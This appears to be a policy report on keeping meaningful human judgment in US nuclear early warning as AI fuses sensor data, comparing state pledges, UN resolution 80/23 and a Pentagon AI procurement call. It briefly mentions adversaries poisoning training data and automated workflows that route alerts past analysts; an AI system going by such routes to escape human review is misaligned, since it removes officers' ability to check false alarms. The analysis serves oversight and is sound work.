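# Human judgment in nuclear warning when AI combines the data: how to specify it and test it

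## How a missile warning reaches the person who decides

Nuclear early warning means detecting a missile attack and telling a country's leaders soon enough for them to respond. In the United States, it is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the sensors, command centers, communication links and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and give nuclear orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that NC3 has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. These systems support the President, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons.

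By the time a missile warning reaches the President, satellites and radars have produced signals, software has sorted them and officers have judged them. This report uses *upstream* to mean everything that happens to warning data and intelligence before the decision-maker sees it. Armed forces plan to use artificial intelligence (AI) upstream, even as nuclear-armed states promise that people will keep control of the weapons. How much the decision-maker can judge depends on what the people and machines upstream pass on. This section shows how by following one suspected launch from the first sensor to the launch crews.

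### From a heat signature to an attack assessment

*Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, divides the warning process into four steps: surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment.

A missile warning starts with the Space-Based Infrared System, a constellation of US Space Force satellites whose sensors detect the heat of a large rocket engine as it burns. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), the satellites send their data to ground stations, which process it and pass it to NORAD in Colorado, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack; to US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which is responsible for the nuclear forces; and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

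*Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes the first sorting of warning data as automatic, done by software before any officer makes a judgment. The system raises an alert when the processed data cross a preset threshold, such as a significant heat signature or a ballistic path. It then calculates the trajectory, the likely impact point and the time to target. A signal that stays below the threshold raises no alert, so probably nobody considers it. An alert shows that a large rocket is climbing but not what it carries, because, as Knight-Boyle points out, warning systems cannot tell a nuclear warhead from a conventional one.

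*Sensor fusion* happens during correlation, when people and software combine readings from several sensors or sources into one track, alert or assessment. The official description already includes intelligence at this step, alongside the sensor data. Radar adds data once the missile has climbed into view. Five large ground radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, track objects in mid-flight, which makes it possible to estimate where a missile came from and where it will land.

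Radar can check an infrared warning because it works on a different physical principle. Sunlight glinting off a cloud might look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it produces no radar echo moving along a ballistic path. The rule that two such different types of sensor must confirm an attack is called *dual phenomenology*. It is the chain's main technical guard against a *false alarm*, a warning of an attack that is not happening.

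Sources differ on how strictly the dual phenomenology rule is applied in practice. Saltini and colleagues write that a US alert goes out only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The Department of Defense says, less strictly, that two independent sources "help clarify the operational situation" and give the assessment the highest possible credibility. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, allows that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the President, and Knight-Boyle writes that a President might order a launch before the radars have contributed any data. The less strict reading fits these accounts better. On that reading, officers require two independent detections for high confidence, but the process does not automatically stop if the second never arrives. Anyone drafting an oversight requirement should therefore not assume that it would stop.

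The rule also depends on geography. The United States has closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, and Hays notes that this leaves the country more exposed to missiles from the south. For those missiles, the radar check may come late or not at all.

In the warning step, officers look at automated displays of the event and then hold voice conferences with the sensor sites to check whether the warning is valid. *Defensive Watch*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine account from the Cold War, describes the NORAD command director contacting sensor sites worldwide while the Pentagon opens a conference, then telling everyone on the line whether the launch threatens North America. NORAD did this routinely for foreign missile launches, so "no threat" was presumably the usual answer. The call gives the officer a source other than the screen, and dropping it to save time would remove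 that source.

The last step produces the *attack assessment*, a warning center's judgment of whether the event is a real attack and how confident the center is. One identifiable person is responsible for this judgment. The NORAD commander weighs the sensor information and judges whether it is valid for North America, and the STRATCOM commander validates missile warnings for other areas. According to DeGering's *What is NORAD's Role in Military Cyber Attack Warning?* (2016), the NORAD commander must give the official assessment to both the US President and the Canadian prime minister.

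DeGering also prints the scale that US Cyber Command uses to assess attacks on computer networks. Its four values are yes, concern, no and pending (too little information to say). The scale covers only cyberattack, but it shows that an official confidence level can express a person's judgment, because the definition of every value refers to the commander's. A *confidence score*, by contrast, is a number that a software system attaches to its own output to indicate how likely that output is to be right. It reflects only what the designers built the system to measure, whereas a commander can answer "pending" because something about the picture looks odd. If the score appears on the commander's display, people may treat it and the commander's confidence level as the same thing, even though no one decided that they should.

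### The conference, the options and the order

People decide, at least in part, whether the President hears of the event. According to Knight-Boyle, the factors that make this likely are high enough confidence among the warning teams, support from other intelligence and, above all, an existing crisis with the adversary. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once commanded STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that the process runs in stages "from the bottom up". Advisers first try to confirm what is happening, more senior people join, and the President comes on the line if they think it necessary. In a massive surprise attack, the STRATCOM commander or the officer in charge of the Pentagon center would probably skip these steps and bring in the President at once.

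Hays describes the escalation as a series of scripted conferences. The early ones assess the warning data, a missile attack conference follows as the indications grow stronger, and a final one oversees the sending of orders.

When the President wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the Pentagon center opens a formal nuclear decision conference. There, the President hears mostly other people's conclusions. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), military advisers describe and assess the possible attack, and the STRATCOM commander explains the options for responding. The President can then choose a prepared plan from the "black book" that a military aide carries, or ask STRATCOM to build a new one, which is feasible for a few weapons but not for hundreds. The President can also do nothing and wait to see whether anything lands.

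That last choice separates three postures. *Launch on warning* means launching after sensors detect an attack but before its warheads land. *Launch under attack*, as Hays uses the term, means waiting for the first nuclear detonations. *Riding out the attack* means waiting until it is over. The United States keeps its preference deliberately vague and plans for elements of all three. Only launch on warning depends entirely on the warning chain, because a sensor error can't be mistaken for a detonation for long. The pressure to launch on warning comes largely from the land-based missiles, which sit in fixed silos and may be destroyed if the President waits.

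To order a strike, the President confirms their identity with a code card, and the Pentagon center turns the order into a short encrypted message. Launch crews compare the codes in the message with codes from their own safes. For land-based missiles, votes from two of a squadron's five crews are enough to launch. Nobody can recall a missile after launch.

These elaborate safeguards test whether the order is genuine, not whether the attack is real. Knight-Boyle writes that launch officers have effectively no context for the order they receive; only the senior officers at the command center and the STRATCOM commander have enough warning information to question it. A false alarm that gets through the conference therefore faces no further check, and adding another key or code at the launch site would not catch it.

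Public sources allow only a rough comparison with other countries. Saltini and colleagues group Russia with the United States as countries with vast, decades-old systems that link hundreds of sites under a single decision-maker. China has a much simpler system with no Cold War hardware to retrofit, so it can install new technology quickly. Its declared policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, but that leaves open whether it would launch on warning. India and Pakistan place authority in bodies led by their prime ministers and keep their command hubs close to the political center. An outsider cannot tell from this who in Moscow or Beijing makes the attack assessment, or what is on their screen.

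### Intelligence that an attack is coming

Before a launch, leaders may also receive intelligence that an adversary is preparing to attack. Military usage generally calls this strategic warning and calls the detection of a launch tactical warning. Hensley, Caviness and colleagues, in *Understanding the Indications and Warning Efforts of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense*, want US commands to identify and combine both. The terms need to be defined because Saltini and colleagues also use "strategic warning" for launch detection.

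An invented crisis in Hays shows how the two kinds of warning combine. Intelligence reports indicate that Russian strategic forces have gone to heightened alert and are dispersing mobile missiles. US satellites then register ambiguous heat signatures consistent with launch preparations. The American system moves to its most sensitive posture, although Russia has fired nothing. People give more weight to an ambiguous sensor reading when they already expect an attack. That is reasonable if the intelligence is sound, but mistaken intelligence leads them to accept weaker sensor evidence when they should require stronger evidence.

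AI can be used in both sensor warning and intelligence analysis, but the checks are different. A program that classifies infrared signals works on physical measurements, and its results can be checked against radar. Radar offers no such check on a program that picks out missile launchers in satellite photographs or summarizes a week of reports for an analyst, and that program may not even count as part of NC3. The central argument of *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) is that AI in intelligence systems, surveillance sensors and conventional weapons will influence nuclear decisions indirectly, and that the people deciding may not know it. Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, proposes that US leaders should at a minimum require analysts to say when they have used generative AI, which produces text or images, in any assessment that supports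 nuclear options.

Shanahan also argues that such models are too brittle for the work. That argument weakens as models improve, but the one about hidden influence does not, because a leader who doesn't know that a model shaped a report cannot ask what the model left out.

### Rules written by engineers and rules learned from data

The warning system has used software almost from the start. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, trace this history back to SAGE, a 1950s air defense system that linked its control centers through one of the first computer networks. According to Saltini and colleagues, algorithms now combine the raw sensor feeds and characterize threats, and analytical tools compare missile tracks with intelligence databases to assess whether an alert is likely genuine. People verify the output. Even so,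 a clause forbidding machines to judge whether an alert is real would, if read literally, ban equipment already in service.

*Machine learning* changes where the rule comes from. In older systems, engineers write it. A simplified rule might raise an alert if a heat source stays brighter than a set level for a set time and its path fits a ballistic curve. An engineer can read that rule, check which conditions a signal met, and test signals just above and below each limit.

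With machine learning, developers instead collect recorded signals and label each one, for example as "launch" or "no launch". A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside a model, often millions of them, until the model's outputs match the labels. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and usually nobody can work it out from the numbers afterwards. The two approaches overlap somewhat, since engineers have long used recorded data to set thresholds by hand, but a reviewer can still inspect and dispute a hand-set threshold.

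No one has a recording of a large nuclear missile attack, so developers must train the model on test launches, space launches and simulations, and it has to extrapolate in the case that matters most. Engineers who write rules have never observed such an attack either, but reviewers can read their assumptions in the rules. Training data also give an adversary a new target, and the crisis that Hays imagines includes attempts to poison the data by planting misleading examples.

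AI also makes certification harder. Hays describes certification as a formal process to ensure that a warning system performs exactly as intended, without adding ambiguity or error, even under attack. "As intended" has a fairly definite meaning for a written rule, but for a learned rule the intention exists mainly as labeled examples. Hays leaves open how the current standard could be maintained once AI tools help fuse data or direct sensors.

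There is still a case for using these tools. Saltini and colleagues expect AI-driven fusion to reduce false positives and speed up the confirmation of threats. Hays suggests that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and so leave time for longer conferences among more people. These are expectations rather than measured results, but they are plausible because learned models often beat hand-written thresholds at tasks like separating a signal from clutter.

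Three common terms describe people's role in relation to such software. A *human in the loop* must approve an action before it can proceed. A *human on the loop* watches a system that acts by itself and can step in to stop it. With the *human out of the loop*, the system acts and no one is in a position to intervene. In the American chain, the launch order has a human in the loop. When software raises an alert and sends it to the command centers for officers to review, the arrangement is closer to a human on the loop. When a threshold screens out a signal, humans are out of the loop because no one learns of the signal. The same would be true of a learned filter, except that nobody could say beforehand exactly which signals it would drop.

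## What the human-in-the-loop pledges say and what they leave out

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form that people will stay in control of their nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, quotes statements from the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea do not appear in it. Some of the promises cover only the decision to use the weapons, while others also cover the information behind that decision, which software already sorts and combines.

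### The wording compared

The table gives the key words of each text as the Arms Control Association quotes them. NPT stands for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members hold a review conference every few years. The last column shows whether each promise, read literally, covers the information on which leaders base their decision.

| Text | Key words | Covers the information? |
|---|---|---|
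| British defense AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Not mentioned |
| US, British and French paper for the NPT Review Conference, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" what the President decides | Yes |
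| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| Section 1638 of the US defense act for fiscal 2025 | AI "should not compromise" the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | No |
| Pakistan's comment on UN resolution 79/239 | support for "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Not mentioned |
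| China's arms control white paper, November 2025 | "human beings take the ultimate responsibility"; "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Unclear |
| Indian statement to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Not mentioned |
| US report to the NPT Review Conference, May 2026 | in all cases, a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" what the President decides | Yes |
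| Russian report to the 2026 NPT Review Conference | human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |

The most important word in these texts is "informing". It extends the promise to earlier steps such as attack assessment, which informs the President's decision whether a person or a program produces it. The same phrase appears in the "Blueprint for Action", the outcome document of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. Pakistan and the three Western powers endorsed that document, which makes a broader promise than Pakistan's own statement.

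The Biden–Xi statement doesn't include the word "informing", so the United States has made a narrower promise with China than in its own documents. Anyone who keeps the broader promise also keeps the narrower one. But an official who has to show that the United States is keeping "the pledge" can cite the narrower promise, which is easier to meet.

Section 1638 is narrower in a different way. It covers human actions in the *execution* of a presidential decision, meaning the actions of people who come after the President in the chain, such as the officers who send the order and the crews who carry it out. It is also a statement of policy that uses the words "should not", which are weaker than a prohibition. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, cites the section as a law that calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, which is a broader reading than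 the words support. The Arms Control Association cites no later defense act, but Congress passes one every year, so the acts for fiscal 2026 onward are worth checking for changes to the section.

The American wording also changed between 2022 and 2026. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing the President's decision. The 2026 report promises a human in the loop "in all cases" but no longer mentions all critical actions. Read strictly, the 2022 text requires a person at every critical step, while one person somewhere in the process might satisfy the 2026 text. The Arms Control Association treats the 2026 text as a reaffirmation of existing policy, which may be all that was intended. Still, the result of a compliance review could depend on the difference, so the review should state which text it applies.

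China's white paper is hard to classify. The phrase "ultimate responsibility" establishes who answers for a decision, but not who made the judgments behind it. The paper describes the purpose of human control as preventing "unauthorized actions", but a launch that a leader orders because of a false alarm is authorized. It is also unclear whether an early-warning satellite counts as a "relevant weapons system".

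Russia's text is the only one in the table that mentions judgment. *Messages from Moscow*, a newsletter essay on the Russian report, gives a fuller translation, in which Russia also states that its President makes the decision to use nuclear weapons and that the top leadership exercises strict control. The essayist had not seen Russia make such a statement before. Both English versions are unofficial, so conclusions that depend on a single word, such as "decisive", may be unreliable.

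The phrase "human in the loop" fits nuclear warning poorly. The US Department of Defense defined it in 2012 for weapons that need an operator to select and authorize specific targets. A warning system doesn't select targets, so that definition doesn't establish what "in the loop" means for one.

### Three readings and one officer

Suppose software in a warning center combines an infrared detection with a radar track, sets aside two readings that do not fit, and gives the result a confidence score of 97 percent. An officer receives the alert, sees nothing wrong on the display and passes it on. Whether a human was in control depends on how one reads the pledge.

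One reading is that a person must give the final order. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence put it most plainly in 2021, when it recommended that states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". On this reading, the pledge would be met as long as the President makes the decision, whatever the officer does. It would be met even if the center had no officer and the software sent its alerts straight to the White House.

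The 2022 texts can also be read as requiring a person to take part in every critical input. Whether a state has kept its pledge then depends on what counts as one input. If the input is the finished alert, the officer took part by passing it on, and the state has kept its pledge. If fusing the data counts as a separate input, nobody took part in it, and the state has broken its pledge. Software was already fusing the data in 2022, so under this stricter version the United States would have been in breach from the day it made the pledge.

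Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, found that states have yet to specify fully which "critical" actions must stay in human hands. Until they do, each government can define those actions in a way that makes it compliant. The pledges also set no minimum for human "involvement", so a glance and a click may be enough.

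Under the third reading, the test is whether a person could have concluded otherwise. A reviewer needs to know whether the officer could see the two readings that the software set aside, whether there was time to call the radar site, and whether the people in the conference would have heard if the officer had marked the alert as doubtful. Two officers might press the same button after the same number of seconds when only one of them was in a position to judge. An officer who checks the evidence and agrees with the software has still exercised judgment, so a low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that officers aren't exercising it.

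As a working definition based on this third reading, *meaningful human judgment* means that a person has the information, time and authority to reach a conclusion different from the machine's and act on it.

Parts of the definition come from the long debate over autonomous conventional weapons. Su and colleagues summarize a 2024 UN report in which states say that human operators of such weapons should have enough information about the system's capabilities and the situation. States also say that operators should be able to exercise judgment, limit the system's tasks and targets, change its mission, and interrupt it or switch it off.

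That list needs two changes for nuclear warning. It omits time, which may run out first when a missile could land within half an hour. And while switching off an autonomous weapon is often the safe choice, switching off a warning system leaves the country unable to see an attack coming. A warning officer instead needs the authority to contradict the machine while it keeps running, and to have that doubt passed up the chain of command with the alert.

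### Is a promise about the launch decision enough?

There is a good case for limiting the pledge to the final order. That order is one act by a known person, so everyone can tell what would break the pledge. It is harder to agree on what counts as "actions critical to informing" a decision. The narrow pledge has also won support from rival states. The United States and China affirmed it together, and Russia and India have since made statements that include it. To cover earlier steps, negotiators would have to discuss how each country's warning system works, which nuclear-armed states are especially reluctant to reveal.

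The narrow promise also keeps responsibility with leaders, where it belongs. Having publicly promised to decide for themselves, they can't easily blame a machine afterwards, so they have a personal reason to question what they are told. A broader promise, such as one requiring a person to approve every input, could do harm by slowing down a program that would have exposed a false alarm in time.

Singer adds that leaders do not want to give this decision away, which is a reason to believe states will keep the promise. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has authority over nuclear weapons. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. There are also technical obstacles. Training data is lacking, and developers have found it very hard to build AI systems that an adversary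 cannot mislead with manipulated inputs.

However, Singer writes that Biden and Xi found it easy to agree because neither would have considered letting AI decide. If so, the agreement probably changed neither country's plans. Singer is more concerned about deception, miscalculation and weapons that leave less time to respond, all of which can lead to war even if a human makes every decision.

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue against relying on such pledges. Errors can spread undetected through a complex system and reach a person who then relies on them in good faith when making a decision. Operators may also trust the system too much, or distrust it so much that they hesitate over a correct warning. Keeping a human in the loop prevents neither problem, and they think the pledge itself creates a false sense of security.

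Saltini and Pan want states to agree on a measurable limit to the risk, as regulators did for civil nuclear power. By 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. For nuclear command systems, Saltini and Pan give the example of keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million per year.

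To check a system against such a limit, analysts would draw an event tree. The tree starts with a fault, such as an AI system producing data about a threat that doesn't exist, and branches at each safeguard that might catch it. The risk from that fault is the chance that it occurs multiplied by the chance that every safeguard fails.

In an invented example, false threat data appears once in ten years. Redundant systems miss it one time in 100, operators miss it one time in 10, and everyone after them together misses it one time in 1,000. The risk is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10 million per year, which is exactly the limit. If the operators instead approve whatever the software shows them, the risk rises to 1 in a million per year, ten times the limit, even though the number of humans in the loop is the same.

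The method's weak point is its lack of data. Reactor engineers can count how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable counts for presidents or missile attack conferences. Saltini and Pan concede that the method handles human and organizational factors badly, and that states may be unable to calculate the risk with confidence. They think even that result would be useful, because it would show that promises of human control are inadequate. That seems too quick, because a failed calculation would show that the risk is unknown, and a government might reasonably keep a simple rule for that reason. The event tree is still useful without precise numbers, because designers have to state what each human check is supposed to catch.

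Su and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from government documents, which already treat much more than the launch decision as dangerous. Britain's defense AI strategy warns of "machine-speed escalation". Russia's nuclear doctrine, updated in 2024, lists receiving data on ballistic missile launches among its conditions relating to nuclear use. Whatever produces those data therefore influences the decision, even if the President alone gives the order.

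The narrow promise is valuable because it rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. But a President could keep the promise and still start a nuclear war over a false alarm. Anyone writing an oversight requirement for a warning system would still have to work out nearly all of it.

### Resolution 80/23

Most governments without nuclear weapons want a broader commitment. On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, a Mexican initiative on AI in nuclear command systems. The resolution is not legally binding. In the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the operative part has four paragraphs:

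- The Assembly demands that states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI.
- It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this control and put it into practice, and that rule out systems which "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to inform relevant forums voluntarily, as far as national security allows.
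- It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures.
- It puts the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session.

The first demand concerns whole systems, so it seems to cover warning as well as launch, but that depends on what a state counts as NC3. Su and colleagues report that the American definition includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, while in China the term refers mainly to software and applications for command and control. The demand could therefore cover American warning satellites but not Chinese ones. Under the second paragraph, a state would have to explain how it keeps control, which goes beyond any existing pledge.

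The General Assembly vote was 118 in favor and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favor. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) gives the count from the earlier committee stage, 115–8–44.

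Speaking for all three Western governments, France said in its *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The statement also repeated the governments' 2022 promise, including the word "informing". They opposed the resolution while affirming a commitment arguably about as broad as its first demand. In *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), Mennesson and Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, suggest that the nuclear powers wanted to guard against new expectations about their conduct. That would explain the vote better than the stated reason does, but it remains an inference.

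Russia's delegate told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that the resolution was premature and that such discussions should take place mainly among states with nuclear weapons, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), the delegate also argued that states share no definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment could be interpreted in different ways.

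The abstaining states gave different reasons. India's delegate said that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might improve command systems and that states should not stigmatize a whole technology. RSIS reports that Pakistan thought the text overlooked risks outside NC3 and differences in how nuclear-armed states run their systems and disclose information about them. Japan wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

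Switzerland voted for the resolution, but its delegate complained that the text did not address what is specific about ensuring human control over nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), which also records the Indian and Japanese statements. The criticism is fair, because the Assembly demanded "control and oversight" without defining either. As with the 2022 pledge, the officer with the 97 percent alert could therefore be judged either to meet the resolution's demand or to fall short of it.

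A year later, on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons made the same demand, calling on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and citing the risks of AI in command systems. All nine of those states had boycotted the conference, according to an Associated Press report published by 95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

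### Why Russia rejects "meaningful human control"

In comments on an earlier UN resolution about military AI, which the Arms Control Association quotes, Russia called human control over AI-equipped weapons an important constraint and described the human decision-maker as responsible for the use of force. But it opposes including terms such as "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and "explainability" in international agreements because, it says, international law does not clearly define them.

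The objection has some force, because two governments can sign a text containing the word "meaningful", expect different things from it, and later accuse each other of violating it. Russia would rather let states choose how to exercise control, and its comments set out several ways to do so.

But Russia has also resisted efforts to supply the missing definitions. It voted against Resolution 80/23, which called for common understandings, partly because none existed yet. Russia wants the nuclear-armed states to discuss the subject mainly among themselves, but the Arms Control Association finds that the major nuclear-armed states are not in active talks on how to put the principle into practice. In November 2026, Russian opposition weakened the outcome of UN talks on autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), although those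 talks were not about nuclear warning.

Russia's own 2026 report promises that human judgment will have a "decisive" role and doesn't define that term either. Russia probably accepts the undefined word there because it alone interprets its national report, whereas other parties can interpret a treaty. A drafter hoping for Russian agreement should probably leave out adjectives like "decisive" and state what the officer must be able to see, how long they must have and whom they can contradict. Russia might still refuse, but it could no longer object that the words have no clear meaning.

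## Finding where software judges before a person does

To specify what a warning officer must be able to see, we need to know what software has removed, combined or labeled before the officer looks. That requires an inventory of machine judgments. A machine judgment here means any point where the data allowed more than one output, software picked one, and no person confirmed the choice before the result moved on. The inventory covers these judgments whether or not the software counts as AI, so it includes a brightness limit that an engineer set in 1975 as well as a model that a contractor trained last year.

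To make the inventory, a reviewer follows one event from the first sensor reading to the words an officer speaks in the conference, stopping wherever a step removes or changes information. At each stop, the reviewer writes down what the software chooses, who set the rule or what data shaped it, what information it doesn't pass on, and whether the system keeps a copy. The reviewer also notes how a mistake would look to the next person, which is probably the most useful entry because people rarely catch a mistake that looks exactly like a correct result.

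### Eight steps from a signal to a summary

Real systems divide the work differently and repeat some steps, but fusion software generally has to make eight kinds of choice.

| Step | What the software chooses | What may get lost | How an error looks to the next person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a signal | Which readings are strong enough to count | Faint or brief events | An empty screen, as on a quiet day |
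| Discard noise | Which detections are glints, fires or equipment faults | Real events that resemble clutter | A clean display |
| Link readings into a track | Which readings come from the same object | Other ways of joining the same readings | One smooth path |
| Classify the object | Which known type fits best | The runner-up, and the chance of something new | A familiar label |
| Attribute it to a country | Who launched it | The line between what sensors measured and what software inferred | A country's name, stated as fact |
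| Score confidence | How much doubt to report | The reasons for the doubt | A high number |
| Rank alerts | What people see first | Attention for everything lower down | An alert that nobody opens in time |
| Summarize | Which facts to put into words | Caveats, and disagreement between sources | A fluent paragraph that seems complete |

To see how a mistake moves through these steps, suppose a country launches a satellite from its coast just as sunlight glints off high cloud nearby. The software compares the brightness of each spot in the sensor's view with a threshold, and both spots exceed it. A lower threshold would catch fainter rockets but also more glints, so wherever engineers set it, they trade missed launches against false detections. Warning software has involved this trade-off for decades. Hays describes an American radar network from the 1950s that needed automatic processing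 to filter cluttered returns, and satellites that by the 1970s picked out missile plumes by their infrared signature.

The noise filter should now remove the glint, but this one is brighter and lasts longer than most, so it gets through. What counts as noise depends on what the designers were looking for. Sodders, in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, quotes a Space Force colonel, Stevie Medeiros, who says that data the service sorted in the past may contain "remnants of other mission areas" and have other uses. Those remnants can't be recovered if the system deletes what it filters out.

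To build a track, the software predicts where the rocket should appear in the next image, draws a margin around that point and adds any detection inside the margin to the track. The glint falls inside the margin, so the software adds it, and the track now bends away from a route into orbit and toward one that would come down on another continent. The officer sees a single curve, and nothing shows the officer that the software could have treated the rocket and the glint as separate objects.

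The classifier compares the curve with the types on its list and picks ballistic missile as the best fit. A classifier that must choose from a fixed list will always find a best fit, even for an object unlike anything in its training data, so the list needs an "unknown" option. Attribution is easy here because the path starts on land. If it had started at sea, the sensors could have measured the position but not identified the owner. The software would have had to infer the country from intelligence about whose submarines were in the area, but the screen would still show a country's name, just as it does for a launch from land.

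Software may calculate a confidence score as if its earlier choices were correct, so anyone who relies on the score needs to know what those choices were. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the readings belong to one object and, if they do, a 95 percent chance that the object is a missile. The chance that the software has correctly tracked a missile is then 0.80 × 0.95, or 76 percent, but the officer sees 95 percent if the display shows only the classifier's score.

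The high score puts the alert at the top of the list. A radar site's message that it has seen nothing so far appears further down. The summary omits that message and describes a probable ballistic missile launch with high confidence. Every program after the linking step worked correctly on what it received. To find the mistake, an officer would have to go back five steps to a choice that the display doesn't show.

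### The Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) is the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. Its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for proposals that closed on 24 September 2026, shows how many of these choices one product can contain. DIU wants AI-based software that turns "fragmented sensor data" into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. DIU says existing tools struggle to tell closely spaced objects apart (the linking problem from the invented case), to follow emerging threats and to keep threat models current.

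The data sources are live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports. The software would therefore combine physical measurements with analysts' reports, which may themselves rest on earlier machine judgments. DIU lists detection, correlation, classification, attribution and confidence scoring as tasks, and wants the software to assign events to "specific threat actors, platforms, or patterns". It also hopes the software will find patterns and make predictions far beyond what human analysts could alone. Analysts would have trouble checking such results by repeating the analysis.

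The software will have to discard and rank data because of the volume, though DIU lists neither as a task. It must handle a normal flow of about 20 to 30 megabytes per minute and bursts of up to about 5 gigabytes per minute, roughly 170 to 250 times as much. It must display results within 5 seconds of receiving the data, with a goal of 2 seconds. At the burst rate, more than 400 megabytes arrive in 5 seconds. No person can look through that much data in that time, so the software makes every judgment within the 5-second limit.

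DIU's time limit for the software ends when the result appears, so it doesn't prevent an officer from reviewing the result afterwards. But DIU sets no minimum time for that review.

Several of the requirements would help a reviewer. Outputs must come with transparent reasoning, confidence scores and *provenance*, the record of which sources and processing steps produced a piece of information. Companies must also give the government enough documentation to evaluate the algorithms, models, and training and test data. With good provenance, the officer in the invented case could have clicked on the alert and found that one of its readings was close to a bright cloud.

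But the call doesn't say how detailed that record must be. A list of the sources behind an alert would count as "provenance", but an officer could disagree on the evidence only with a full account that includes the readings the software set aside and the other tracks it could have drawn. The confidence scores may also go unchecked, because DIU lists the ability to validate a model against representative test cases as a feature of a strong proposal, not a requirement. Unless someone has compared the scores with real outcomes, an officer can't tell how far to trust them.

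DIU wants alerts that can support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". The software would have two outputs, a visual display for operators and a fast machine-to-machine connection that drives automated command-and-control processes. The same alert could therefore reach an officer and another program at the same moment. The call doesn't specify:

- who decides which alerts go to an analyst and which go straight to a machine, and whether a high score alone can move an alert from one route to the other
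- whether the analyst can see discarded readings, and how long the analyst has
- whether an analyst's correction also reaches the machines that have already received the alert

These gaps exist partly because this is an early call for prototypes, and DIU may settle human review in the contracts. The engine isn't a nuclear launch system, and the project description doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, places it in missile defense, where operators have few interceptors and must quickly decide when and where to use them. An automated workflow can make sense there. If a program sends a false track to an interceptor battery, the result is probably a wasted interceptor.

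A track that helps to aim an interceptor would also be useful to a warning center, however, and DIU wants the software to work with existing government data pipelines, command systems and mission systems. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) already cites the project as an example of how AI could support nuclear early warning. No public document establishes that the software will be used for nuclear warning, but nothing in the call rules it out. An inventory should therefore record where each output goes as well as why the buyer bought the software. An alert with an acceptable error rate for missile defense may be much too unreliable for a conference with the President.

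After a successful prototype, the government can award a production contract without another competition, so there may be no later round in which an official can add a human-review clause. DIU also favors companies that can retrain and redeploy their models automatically. Each retraining can change which signals the software drops, so an accurate inventory may become wrong within a few months.

### In service, in development and proposed

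Lin points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that nobody outside government knows how any given country uses AI for any given task in nuclear command and control. Public statements still allow a rough sorting of these uses, at least for the United States.

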